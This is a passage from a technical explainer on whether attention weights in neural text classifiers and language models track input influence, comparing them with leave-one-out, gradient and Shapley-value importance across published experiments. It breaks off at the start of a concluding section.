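Attention weights are guaranteed to be proportional to input influence under three conditions:

1. The encoder does not mix, so each state depends only on its own token.
2. Removing any token changes the value of its own state by the same amount, $a$.
3. The attention weights stay fixed.

The effect of removing token $j$ is then $a\,\alpha_j$, so the effects match the attention weights in both ranking and proportions. Agreement can still occur when a condition fails, but it isn't guaranteed. For example, the mixed encoder above gave τ = 1 with inputs of size 1.

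Actually deleting a token never meets the third condition exactly, because the remaining weights must again sum to one. If all three values in the example were 1 and there were no mixing, deleting any token would leave the average at 1, so every leave-one-out score would be zero regardless of the weights.

The condition on mixing has a special role, because without mixing a token's own weight scales the weight path as well. Changing $x_j$ then affects only the score $s_j$, and the derivative reduces to

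$$\frac{dy}{dx_j} = \alpha_j\left[\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_j} + (h_j - y)\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_j}\right]$$

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, prove the full vector version for a classifier with a single attention layer directly above the embeddings. Both terms contain the token's weight, and Lopardo et al. suggest that this explains part of the correlation between attention and gradients in such a model. A word whose weight is close to zero therefore has little influence there unless the bracket is very large. In a BiLSTM, such a word can still have a large influence, because the other-state path does not contain $\alpha_j$.

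Lopardo and colleagues point out that the bracket can be negative, in which case a token with a positive attention weight pushes the output toward the negative class. If the final layer maps a token's vector to zero, the token adds nothing to the weighted sum, whatever its attention weight.

For contrast, Jain and Wallace included an encoder without mixing, which passes each embedding separately through the same small layer. This encoder and their fixed-weight gradients together meet the first and third conditions, so any disagreement between attention and gradient importance in that model must come from differences in the size of what the weights multiply. Their BiLSTM adds mixing, which they suspected caused its attention to disagree with gradient importance.

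### How the example differs from a real BiLSTM

The example proves that ranking words by attention weight can give the opposite order from ranking them by influence. It cannot show how often this happens, because its numbers were chosen to produce a reversal and it simplifies a real BiLSTM in several ways.

By one measure, trained encoders spread influence over the input at least as widely as the example does. Meister and colleagues measured how evenly the input tokens influence a single state, on a scale from 0 (one token has all the influence) to 1 (all tokens have the same). BiLSTMs with softmax attention averaged 0.71 on long film reviews and 0.93 on single sentences from reviews. For texts of those average lengths (179 and 19 tokens), the example's factor of 0.8 per position would give about 0.6 and 0.9. The measure counts only changes in the length of the state vector and ignores changes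 in its direction.

The factor of 0.8 is the same for all words and in both directions, but the mixing in a real BiLSTM is less regular because its gates depend on the text. The network is also nonlinear, so the effects of single words no longer add up to the output. For example, removing "not" from "not good" changes how the encoder processes "good".

The example also makes each state a single number, whereas real states are vectors. A large vector can contribute almost nothing to the score if it is nearly at right angles to $\theta$. The example's weights are set by hand and at most rescale after a deletion, whereas a BiLSTM recomputes them.

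Finally, the example omits the sigmoid. The film review's predicted value of 0.01 corresponds to a score of about −4.6. Raising that score by 1.328 would increase the prediction by 0.027, whereas lowering it by the same amount would reduce the prediction by only 0.007. Two words that change the score by the same amount can therefore have very different leave-one-out importance if one raises the score and the other lowers it.

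## How far attention weights and leave-one-out importance disagree

Jain and Wallace measured how far attention weights differ from input influence. They trained attention models for twelve tasks and, for every test text, compared the attention weights with leave-one-out importance and gradient importance.

### Tasks, models and procedure

In seven of the tasks, the model chooses between two classes. It classifies film reviews as positive or negative, using single sentences in SST and whole reviews in IMDB. In ADR Tweets, it decides whether a tweet mentions an adverse drug reaction. In 20 Newsgroups it separates baseball posts from hockey posts, and in AG News it separates world news from business news. In Diabetes, it predicts whether a hospital discharge summary carries the diagnosis code for diabetes, and in Anemia it predicts from a discharge summary whether the patient's anemia is acute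 or chronic.

In four tasks, the model answers questions. In CNN, the answer is one of the names in a news article. In the three bAbI tasks, the model must find one, two or three supporting statements in a short artificial story. In the remaining task, SNLI, the model decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In all five tasks, the query comes from the question or the second sentence, and the attention weights cover the other text.

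Jain and Wallace mainly used a BiLSTM encoder, which they compared with an encoder that does not mix information between tokens, called "average". Their published results are for additive attention. Scaled dot-product attention, which scores a state by its dot product with the query, gave generally comparable results.

For each text, the procedure was as follows:

1. Run the trained model and record its attention weights and its prediction.
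2. Compute every token's gradient importance with the attention weights held fixed.
3. Compute every token's leave-one-out importance, as the total variation distance between the predictions with and without it.
4. Calculate Kendall τ between the attention weights and gradient importance, and between the attention weights and leave-one-out importance.

In step 2, Jain and Wallace stop the gradient at the attention layer because the heatmap shows the weights from that layer. Leave-one-out importance does not require this choice, and they describe its results as comparable to the gradient results.

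### Results for the BiLSTM

The table gives the mean τ between attention weights and leave-one-out importance. Cells with several numbers give one for each class. The order is negative then positive for SST and IMDB, and without then with the diagnosis for Diabetes.

| Task | Average length in tokens | Mean τ | Share of texts with significant τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 47% / 47% |
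| IMDB | 179 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 99% / 98% |
| ADR Tweets | 20 | 0.29 / 0.40 | 44% / 69% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 28% / 51% |
| AG News | 36 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 80% / 73% |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 100% / 100% |
| Anemia | 2,188 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 100% / 100% |
| CNN | 761 | 0.16 | 95% |
| bAbI, one statement | 8 | 0.23 | 45% |
| bAbI, two statements | 67 | 0.11 | 40% |
| bAbI, three statements | 421 | 0.31 | 94% |
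| SNLI | 14 | 0.44 / 0.43 / 0.44 | 60% / 59% / 61% |

Every mean τ is positive, so attention weights carry some information about which words matter, but not much. Even at 0.44, the highest mean, the two rankings disagree on about 28 of every 100 pairs of words, and at 0.05 they disagree on 47 or 48. Poor models don't explain the disagreement, since the BiLSTM reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.94 on 20 Newsgroups, the task with the lowest τ.

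Individual texts also vary around these means, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 on SST and 0.07 on IMDB. The attention weights for one short sentence may therefore rank its words almost as leave-one-out does, or in a nearly unrelated order.

### Why weak correlations are significant in long texts

τ is half as high on CNN as on SST, but it is statistically significant for 95% of the CNN texts and only 47% of the SST texts, because the CNN texts are longer. A τ is significant if a value that large would be unlikely for two unrelated rankings. Unrelated rankings often agree fairly well by chance in a short text, but hardly ever in a long one.

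The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' article *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* gives the variance of τ for two unrelated rankings of $n$ items, from which the usual 5% threshold follows:

$$|\tau| > 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

With 19 tokens, the average length in SST, τ has to exceed 0.33 to be significant. The mean τ on SST is almost exactly 0.33, which is consistent with about half of the sentences reaching significance. The threshold falls to 0.10 for the 179 tokens of an average IMDB review, 0.05 for a CNN article and 0.03 for a discharge summary in the Diabetes task. A correlation of 0.04 would be significant for a summary of that length, though the two measures would agree on the order of just 52 of every 100 pairs of tokens. Jain and Wallace likewise note that some correlation tends to exist in their results and that longer documents have enough words to detect it.

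The formula also treats the words of a text as independent. BiLSTM states at neighboring positions share much of their content, so their attention weights are probably correlated, and the true thresholds may be somewhat higher.

### Two yardsticks for a low τ

Jain and Wallace call how strong the correlation should be "an admittedly subjective question", so their argument depends on comparing this correlation with others.

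Leave-one-out importance agreed with gradient importance better than with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. SNLI was the only exception. Gradient importance also agreed better with leave-one-out than with attention, by about 0.25, even though gradients leave out changes in the attention weights and leave-one-out includes them. If two imperfect measures of influence agree with each other much better than either agrees with attention, attention probably measures something other than influence. This inference would be weaker if leave-one-out and gradients shared the same errors, which is possible because both examine one word at a time.

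The average τ between attention weights and leave-one-out importance was about 0.375 higher with the averaging encoder than with the BiLSTM. With gradients as the reference, mean τ ranged from 0.48 to 0.84 for the averaging encoder and from 0.08 to 0.47 for the BiLSTM. On 20 Newsgroups, it was about 0.65 for the averaging encoder and 0.1 for the BiLSTM.

Both kinds of model are trained on the same texts and use the same attention formula, but only the BiLSTM moves information between positions, so Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing causes attention weights and leave-one-out importance to disagree.

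This is good evidence that context mixing is the cause, but not proof. The models are trained separately, so besides mixing they can differ in what their attention selects, how evenly it spreads the weights and how large the states are. On the question-answering tasks, the averaging encoder was also markedly less accurate, so the comparison there uses a model that has not learned the task well. Part of that encoder's high agreement also comes from its design. Without mixing, a word's attention weight scales its entire effect on the average, so τ would tend to be high even if the attention layer had learned nothing useful. A stronger test would vary the amount of mixing within one type of encoder, or compare words with states inside a single model.

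In their BiLSTMs, Meister and colleagues measured the effect of leaving out each input word and, separately, of leaving out each encoder state.

| Task | Mean τ, attention and leaving out words | Mean τ, attention and leaving out states |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| SST | 0.35 | 0.49 |

Both columns come from the same trained models with the same attention weights, so the drop in agreement from states to words must arise in the encoder. It occurs either because states contain information about other words or because some words affect the states more strongly than others. Some agreement between attention weights and the importance of states is again built in, because each state enters the average in proportion to its weight. On SST the drop is small, and attention agrees only moderately even with the importance of states.

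*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) also finds that attention ranks states well. It measures the mutual information between the states and the model's output, which is how much knowing a state reduces uncertainty about the output. For BiLSTMs with additive attention, the rankings by mutual information and by attention had an average τ of 0.92. This value can't be compared with the ones above, because the study first averages attention by rank over the whole test set and then uses a version of τ that gives heavily attended ranks more influence.

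### Noise from unimportant words

Because Kendall τ counts every pair of words equally, attention could pick out the right words and still have a low τ.

In a text of 179 tokens, only 1,735 of the 15,931 pairs include any of the ten most important words, so those words have little effect on τ. If attention and leave-one-out put the same ten words at the top in the same order, but ranked the other 169 in unrelated orders, the expected τ would be 0.11, well below the 0.30 that Jain and Wallace found for IMDB. τ could still be 0.30 if the ten most influential words had the ten lowest attention weights, as long as the rankings of the remaining words agreed with a τ of 0.46.

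Jain and Wallace have two replies to this objection. Noise from irrelevant words should lower the correlation between leave-one-out and gradients just as much, but that correlation is considerably higher. The noise should also lower τ for the averaging encoder, whose texts have just as many irrelevant words, but it doesn't.

These replies show that unimportant words do not make τ low for every pair of measures, but not where in the ranking attention disagrees with the other measures. Leave-one-out and gradients both measure how the same model responds to its input, so they may agree even about the tiny effects of "the" and "to", while the attention weights on those words are arbitrary. The disagreement would then be real but limited to words that nobody looks at in a heatmap. Jain and Wallace left this possibility open, noting that agreement might be strong for the top $k$ words. They saw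 difficulties in choosing $k$ and in measuring correlation between two lists that do not contain the same words.

Neely and Schouten (2020), in *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance*, replaced softmax with sparsemax, which can set attention weights to exactly zero, and let $k$ be the number of nonzero weights. To compare lists with different members, they used a generalization of Kendall τ that they found already implemented in Jain and Wallace's code.

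With additive attention, the results were very different. Mean τ between the top words by attention and by leave-one-out was 0.82 for both classes of SST, and 0.85 and 0.91 for the two classes of IMDB. Over all words, mean τ for the same models was between 0.21 and 0.29. Neely and Schouten conclude that attention can provide a noisy explanation, and they believe that most people use a heatmap to find the few most important words rather than to rank every word.

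The result does not carry over to the models Jain and Wallace tested. When Neely and Schouten compared top words, ordinary additive softmax attention had a τ of only 0.26 to 0.37 with leave-one-out. Sparse dot-product attention gave 0.62 and 0.44 on IMDB, but 0.18 and 0.01 on SST. The SST values were almost the same for non-zero words as for all words, so this attention probably set few weights to zero there. The high values for sparse additive attention also varied widely between texts, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.37. Very short lists could produce this spread, because agreement on two or three words tends to be either nearly perfect or poor.

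Meister and colleagues correlated the full rankings and came to a less favorable view of sparse attention. On IMDB, τ between attention and the importance of the input words fell as they made the attention sparser. Both findings can be true, since a sparse model gives most words a weight of zero and so loses the order softmax gave them. The top-$k$ figures matter more to someone who looks only at the shaded words, but so far they support only one kind of attention on two sentiment datasets.

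### When a few words are decisive

In the Diabetes task, a few words indicate almost with certainty that a patient has the disease. Jain and Wallace report that attention agrees better with the importance measures in such cases, and they mention adverse drug reactions as another example. Their experiments with altered attention weights fit this explanation. When the model classifies a patient as diabetic, shifting attention to other words changes the prediction, which often does not happen elsewhere.

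The correlations only partly support the explanation. Mean τ with leave-one-out is higher in the positive class for tweets (0.40 against 0.29), but lower for Diabetes (0.38 for summaries with the diagnosis against 0.44 for those without). Values for Anemia are just as high, although the paper mentions no decisive words for it.

Kendall τ is poor at detecting agreement about a handful of words in a text this long. With 1,858 tokens, five decisive words take part in only about 0.5% of all pairs. Moving those words from the best possible attention ranking to the worst changes τ by about 0.01 at most, so the difference of 0.06 between the classes must come mainly from the other 1,853 tokens. The case for treating Diabetes as an exception therefore depends on the results with altered weights, not on τ.

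### Replications and other tasks

Wiegreffe and Pinter, who rejected much of the rest of the paper, called the correlation experiments "convincing" and focused on the altered attention weights instead. However, they excluded the two news datasets from their analysis because a BiLSTM that weighted all states equally did nearly as well as one with learned attention. Attention weights could be rather arbitrary when learning them barely improves the model. This might explain the very low τ on 20 Newsgroups, but τ on AG News, the other excluded dataset, is about as high as on SST.

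The basic result has held up in repeated experiments. Neely and Schouten rewrote the code and found even weaker agreement between softmax attention and leave-one-out. Their values were 0.21 and 0.17 for the two classes of SST, and 0.17 and 0.25 for those of IMDB. Meister and colleagues used BiLSTMs and got values close to the original ones on both datasets.

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the comparison with gradients on notes that averaged 2,600 to 3,900 tokens. The tasks included predicting whether a patient would return to intensive care, die within a year or have complications after surgery. Mean τ was 0.24 to 0.49 for BiLSTMs and 0.55 to 0.89 for the encoder without mixing. The correlation was significant in every document, as expected for notes this long.

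Agreement may depend on the task. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) reports that attention weights correlate with importance measures when the model computes the weights from two vectors that both depend on the input, as in sentence-pair tasks and translation. Jain and Wallace's results fit this only partly. SNLI, where the second sentence supplies the query, has one of the highest correlations between attention and leave-one-out importance, but CNN and the bAbI task with two statements, which also take the query from the input, have some of the lowest.

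All these text datasets are in English. One of the few tests on other material used programming code. Neely and Schouten describe a 2019 study by Bui, Yu and Jiang that removed single statements from programs and compared the effect on a classifier with its attention weights. The mean correlation was 0.65. Using statements may raise the correlation because they are much larger units than words, and mixing between tokens in the same statement does not lower it.

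For image classifiers, *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021) reports a τ of about 0.05 between the attention weights of image features and the features' gradient-based importance, for most of 10,000 test images. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.7. Cosine similarity can easily be that high for two lists of positive numbers even when their orders differ, so the apparent agreement depends heavily on the measure used.

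Replacing the BiLSTM with a transformer makes the comparison harder to interpret. Meister and colleagues put an attention layer on top of a small two-layer transformer. The attention layer's weights had a mean τ with leave-one-out of 0.20 on IMDB, 0.05 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.33 on SST, no better than for the BiLSTM. With gradients, τ was 0.67, 0.54 and 0.72. These gradients measure sensitivity, because Meister and colleagues did not multiply them by the embeddings. Whether attention counts as a good guide to this model therefore depends almost entirely on which measure it is compared with. Leaving out states instead of words gave no higher τ, at 0.10, 0.05 and 0.16, so the sharp contrast between words and states in the BiLSTM does not extend to this transformer.

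In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) tested five newer importance measures: LIME, integrated gradients (which adds up gradients on the way from a blank input to the real one), DeepLIFT (which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input) and two versions of SHAP. Attention in a BiLSTM agreed weakly with each measure on all five datasets, with mean τ between 0.01 and 0.32. On the two film-review datasets, the five measures agreed with one another at 0.44 to 0.97, which reproduces Jain and Wallace's first comparison with better measures.

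A low τ between attention and other importance measures is no reason to single out attention when those measures also disagree with each other. On SNLI, a sentence-pair dataset, attention agreed with DeepLIFT at 0.32, while LIME agreed with DeepLIFT at only 0.17. SNLI was also Jain and Wallace's one exception, though their model computed attention differently. Neely and colleagues also tested DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer, combining the attention weights of all layers into one score per token. *Order in the Court* (2021), an earlier version of their study, reports that measures other than attention agreed with one another at 0.43 on average in the BiLSTM but at 0.11 in DistilBERT. Attention agreed with them at 0.18 in the BiLSTM and 0.17 in DistilBERT, so in the transformer it was closer to the other measures than they were to each other.

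For one film-review sentence, most of the DistilBERT heatmaps highlighted roughly the same words, yet the average τ between them was 0.01. Neely and colleagues take this as a reason to stop using rank correlation to judge attention at all. They add that choosing a suitable $k$ across models and tasks is difficult and has given mixed results. They recommend trying several explanation methods and having people check which ones match their intuition for the case at hand. However, that would test whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful, which is the question in dispute.

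## Whether leave-one-out is a fair test of attention

Low agreement between attention weights and leave-one-out importance counts against attention only if leave-one-out measures influence well. Leave-one-out undervalues words that duplicate one another and runs the model on texts with a word missing. Some researchers also reject judging one explanation method by its agreement with another.

### Redundant words

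Suppose a sigmoid classifier starts from a score of 0 and two words in a text each add 3, giving a score of 6 and a probability of 0.998. Deleting either word lowers the probability to 0.953, so each has a leave-one-out importance of 0.045. If the text contained only one of them, deleting it would lower the probability from 0.953 to 0.5, a change of 0.453. The word adds 3 to the score in both texts but looks about a tenth as important when the other word is present. The two importance scores sum to 0.09, although the words together raised the probability by 0.498.

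Shapley values, which come from game theory, correct for this by averaging over subsets of the words. A word's Shapley value is the average change it causes when the words enter the text one at a time in random order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ words, $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those words come before word $i$. With two words there are two orders, and each word adds 0.453 when it comes first and 0.045 when it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.249, and the two words' Shapley values sum to the full 0.498. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the SHAP method on these values in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

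The sigmoid by itself has little effect on a comparison of rankings. It shrinks the measured importance of all words that support the prediction but keeps them in order. It can misrank words that oppose the prediction, because Jain and Wallace ignore whether the probability rises or falls. At a score of 6, deleting a word that contributes +1 moves the probability by 0.0042, while deleting one that contributes −3 moves it by only 0.0023.

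Redundancy in the score itself is a more serious problem for leave-one-out. A model might add 3 to its score if a review contains "awful", "terrible" or both, and 0.5 if it contains "slow". In a review with all three words, deleting "awful" or "terrible" alone leaves the score unchanged, so leave-one-out ranks "slow" first. The Shapley values are 1.5 for "awful", 1.5 for "terrible" and 0.5 for "slow". Attention weights of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 for the same words would roughly match the Shapley values but look wrong by leave-one-out.

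However, *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) criticizes Shapley values for the opposite fault. If either of two components is enough to produce the full output, each gets half the credit, and the values don't show that either one could be removed without changing the output. A reader of a heatmap could reasonably want leave-one-out, which measures whether the output would have changed without the word, or Shapley values, which divide the credit among the words.

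An exact calculation needs one model run for each subset of the words, or $2^n$ runs for $n$ words, as *llmSHAP* (2025) counts them. The 51-token film review would take about 2.3 quadrillion runs, against 52 for leave-one-out. *llmSHAP* also describes a version that needs fewer runs because it varies only the words inside a short sliding window. With 47 overlapping windows of five tokens, the review would need about 1,500 runs. But the words outside the window stay in place, so two duplicates twenty tokens apart would still make each other look unimportant.

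Redundancy probably lowered some of Jain and Wallace's correlations, but it doesn't easily explain why attention agreed with leave-one-out so much better in their averaging encoder than in the BiLSTM, since both encoders processed the same texts with the same redundancy.

### Texts with a word missing

Any such measure must also define what it means for a word to be absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) compares two common definitions for Shapley values: replacing the absent inputs with reference values, or averaging over their likely values given the other inputs. These are equivalent only if the inputs are independent, but words in a text depend on one another.

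*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) shows how the choice of replacement can mislead. A classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun." a probability of 0.979 of being positive. Replacing the second comma with the padding token, which normally fills unused space, lowers this to 0.890, so the comma appears to matter. But replacing it with "a" gives 0.977. Kim and colleagues therefore average the output over likely replacements, weighting each by the probability BERT assigns it in that position. With this method, words that annotators had marked as neutral had an average importance score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 with padding.

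A model's prediction can also stay the same after a text stops making sense. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word while the prediction stayed the same. They chose the words by gradient, which in their tests selected the same ones as leave-one-out. Given a passage, one model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. It gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when the question was reduced to "did".

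Questions about passages shrank to an average of 2.3 words, and sentences in an implication task shrank to 1.5. People scored 31.7 on the shortened questions, compared with 80.6 on the full ones. The importance rankings were also unstable. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important when one unimportant word was removed.

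It is less clear that this discredits leave-one-out. In another example, a passage says where two football teams practiced, and the model still answers correctly when the team's name is deleted from the question. Leave-one-out would rate the name as unimportant, and Feng and colleagues point out that this correctly exposes a fault in the model. Most of their strange results also appear only after several deletions, whereas leave-one-out makes only one.

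*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) measured how much accuracy BERT classifiers lose in each case. The table gives the loss in percentage points for film reviews (SST), sentence pairs (e-SNLI) and questions about longer passages (MultiRC).

| Change to the text | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| One word replaced by BERT | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |
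| About half the words deleted | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

Deleting one word does little damage, and replacing it with a plausible one does only slightly less. Pham and colleagues found no evidence that Kim and colleagues' averaging explains predictions better than plain deletion. Averaging also works poorly when a word is easy to predict. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, so the replacement is nearly always "hot" again. The word's importance stayed near zero even after the researchers randomized the classifier's last layer. This is another form of the redundancy problem, since the neighboring words already make "hot" predictable.

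The method of removal matters more when many words are removed. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random from the inputs of two transformers, BERT and RoBERTa. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the tokens with BERT's mask symbol or stopped the model from attending to them. Compared with the best method, deletion lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more on film reviews, and zero vectors by up to 10.45. Averaging over likely words was regularly more than 10 points worse. When they also trained BERT on texts with missing tokens, the differences among the methods they retested almost disappeared, and accuracy on intact texts fell by only 0.7 points on average.

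Hase and colleagues argue that the model was never trained to handle texts with missing words, so its output on them depends partly on its random initial weights. People who read an explanation expect it to reflect what the model learned from data. The usual account of the problem is different. Bastings and Filippova, for example, warn that a drop in probability may come from the oddness of the text rather than the loss of an important word. Hase and colleagues reply that for one trained model there is no such ambiguity, because removing the word changed the output. Their diagnosis seems better, and it explains why training on incomplete texts helps.

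Pham and colleagues also tested leave-one-out with such training. They deleted the 10% of tokens that it ranked highest in each film review and trained new classifiers on the remaining text. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6%, compared with 89.2% after random deletions. Because the new classifiers were trained on incomplete texts, unfamiliarity with such texts can't explain the gap. Leave-one-out therefore does find words that matter, at least near the top of its ranking.

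It is less certain that the rest of the ranking is meaningful. Kendall τ also counts words whose deletion barely changes the output, and the method of removal could easily determine their order. Most of this evidence comes from BERT, not BiLSTMs. But gradient importance, which deletes nothing, also agreed poorly with attention in Jain and Wallace's BiLSTMs, so the unnatural texts created by deletion can't fully explain the disagreement.

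### Agreement as a criterion

Neely and colleagues object to the comparison itself. For each task, they trained three copies of a BiLSTM and three of DistilBERT, and explained 500 test texts per copy. Besides film reviews and SNLI, they used MNLI, which has the same task as SNLI, and Quora, where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. The table shows the mean τ between attention and the five other measures, averaged here over the five, next to the mean τ between two approximations of SHAP.

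| Dataset | BiLSTM: attention and other measures | BiLSTM: two versions of SHAP | DistilBERT: attention and other measures | DistilBERT: two versions of SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| SST-2 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| MNLI | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Quora | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| SNLI | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

On every dataset, attention in DistilBERT agreed more closely with the other measures than the two versions of SHAP did with each other, so a low τ for that model can't be evidence against attention alone.

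Neely and colleagues also doubt that a single correct ranking exists. When two sentences contradict each other because of one word in each, neither word is clearly more important. Several rankings could then be equally faithful and still have a low τ with one another.

These are good reasons not to treat agreement between measures as proof, but it can still be evidence. On film reviews in the BiLSTM, even methods as different as LIME and integrated gradients agreed at 0.65 and 0.50, so attention's low agreement with both is some evidence against it there. In DistilBERT the other measures don't agree with each other, so there is no consensus to compare attention with.

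Bastings and Filippova reach their conclusion by asking what the explanation is for and who will use it, not by measuring correlations. Most papers in the debate are about which input words mattered most for a prediction, and the implied user is a developer, who needs a faithful account more than a convincing one. Methods that use gradients, propagate relevance back through the network or remove inputs were designed for that purpose, whereas attention just happens to supply one number per word. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers validate attention by comparing it with gradients when those researchers could use the gradients themselves.

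Convenience is also a weak defense of attention, since computing a gradient takes only one line of code and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova accept attention for other purposes, and cite a study in which attention trained with human supervision helped people finish a task faster.

Their argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who prefers attention. However, a method designed to measure relevance may still measure it badly, and they concede that some of these methods have proved unreliable. Finding out whether gradients measure relevance better than attention requires an empirical test that doesn't take either one as the standard.

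### Masking the important words and retraining

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, ran such a test on eight of Jain and Wallace's datasets, with the same BiLSTM design:

1. Train the model and rank the tokens of every text by the importance measure.
2. Replace the top 10% with a mask symbol.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and record its performance.
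4. Rank the remaining tokens with the new model, mask another 10%, and continue until everything is masked.

If the measure finds the tokens that matter, performance should fall faster than when the researchers mask tokens at random.

The new ranking in step 4 deals with redundancy. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a model may rely on "great" and ignore "liked". After "great" is removed, the retrained model can use "liked" and do just as well, which would make a faithful measure look useless. The new ranking should put "liked" near the top, so that it is removed next. On the Diabetes records, gradients passed the test only when the ranking was repeated.

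Madsen and colleagues summarize each result as a percentage. A measure would score 100 if performance fell at once to its level with every token masked, 0 if it did no better than random masking, and below 0 if it did worse. These are the BiLSTM results, averaged over five training runs:

| Task | Attention | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
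| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| bAbI, one statement | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 |
| bAbI, two statements | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 |
| bAbI, three statements | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

Attention scored higher than random masking on all eight datasets, though only barely on Anemia. It also scored higher than the plain gradient on all eight, and on SST, IMDB and SNLI the gap is larger than the uncertainty. Gradient × input, the measure most similar to Jain and Wallace's gradient importance, did clearly better than attention on SST and clearly worse on SNLI and Diabetes. No measure was best on every dataset, so Madsen and colleagues advise testing them again for each model and task.

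This is compatible with the low correlations if attention and the other measures disagree mainly about unimportant words. The largest drops in performance usually came within the first 10% or 20% of masked tokens, which suggests that all the measures give noisy rankings of the less important words.

Because the test retrains the model, it evaluates a type of model on a task and can't establish whether one heatmap from one trained model is faithful. Masking can also leak the answer. If a measure picks out "bad" only in negative reviews, masking removes the word only from those reviews, and any remaining "bad" becomes a sign of a positive review.

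Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can make a measure look less faithful than it is, but never more. Leakage may still bias the comparison toward attention, because they computed the gradients for the correct label, whereas attention weights in a review classifier come from the text alone and should leak less. They also didn't test leave-one-out, so they don't compare it directly with attention.

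### Leave-one-out in language models

For a large language model, the practical objection to leave-one-out has been its cost. The parts to remove are usually sentences or paragraphs of a document supplied with a question. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the importance of part $s_i$ as

$$\log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C\setminus\{s_i\})$$

where $R$ is the response the model gave, $Q$ the question and $C$ the document. The model doesn't write a new response. It only calculates how probable the old one would have been without the part. A document of 100 sentences still needs 101 runs.

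AttriBoT approximates these values with three main shortcuts:

- **Caching:** it reuses the calculations for the text before the removed part, which made the process about 1.6 times as fast.
- **Hierarchy:** it removes whole paragraphs first and then tests sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. With ten paragraphs of ten sentences, keeping the best two leaves 20 sentences to test instead of 100.
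- **Smaller models:** it scores the large model's response with a small model of the same family. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the scores from versions with 8 billion and 1 billion correlated with the originals at 0.94 and 0.88.

Together the shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast, and about 30 times as fast as generating the response, with some loss of accuracy. Attention weights summed over all layers were one of the cheap alternatives in the comparison, and AttriBoT gave a better combination of speed and accuracy. (The standard was the large model's own leave-one-out scores, so this doesn't show which method is more faithful.)

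Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, go further and prove that the number of runs can depend only on the permitted error, not on the length of the text. Their proof assumes that the model's output changes smoothly as parts of the text are gradually removed.

None of this solves the problem of redundancy. If two paragraphs state the same fact, removing either changes little, and the hierarchical shortcut may discard both. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) found signs of this problem in language models used as classifiers. They trained a simple linear formula to predict leave-one-out scores from the attention each passage receives. On 20 of 24 models, the formula's top choice matched evidence marked by people more often than leave-one-out's did. The two methods were roughly level when removing one passage could change the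 prediction significantly, and the formula did better otherwise, including when evidence was duplicated. The formula added 2–7% to the running time, while leave-one-out was 33 to 36 times slower. But as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, matching human-marked evidence tests whether a passage is relevant to the question, not whether it influenced the model.

### Which claims about attention survive

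The argument from context mixing, that an attention weight applies to an encoder state and not to a word, never depended on leave-one-out.

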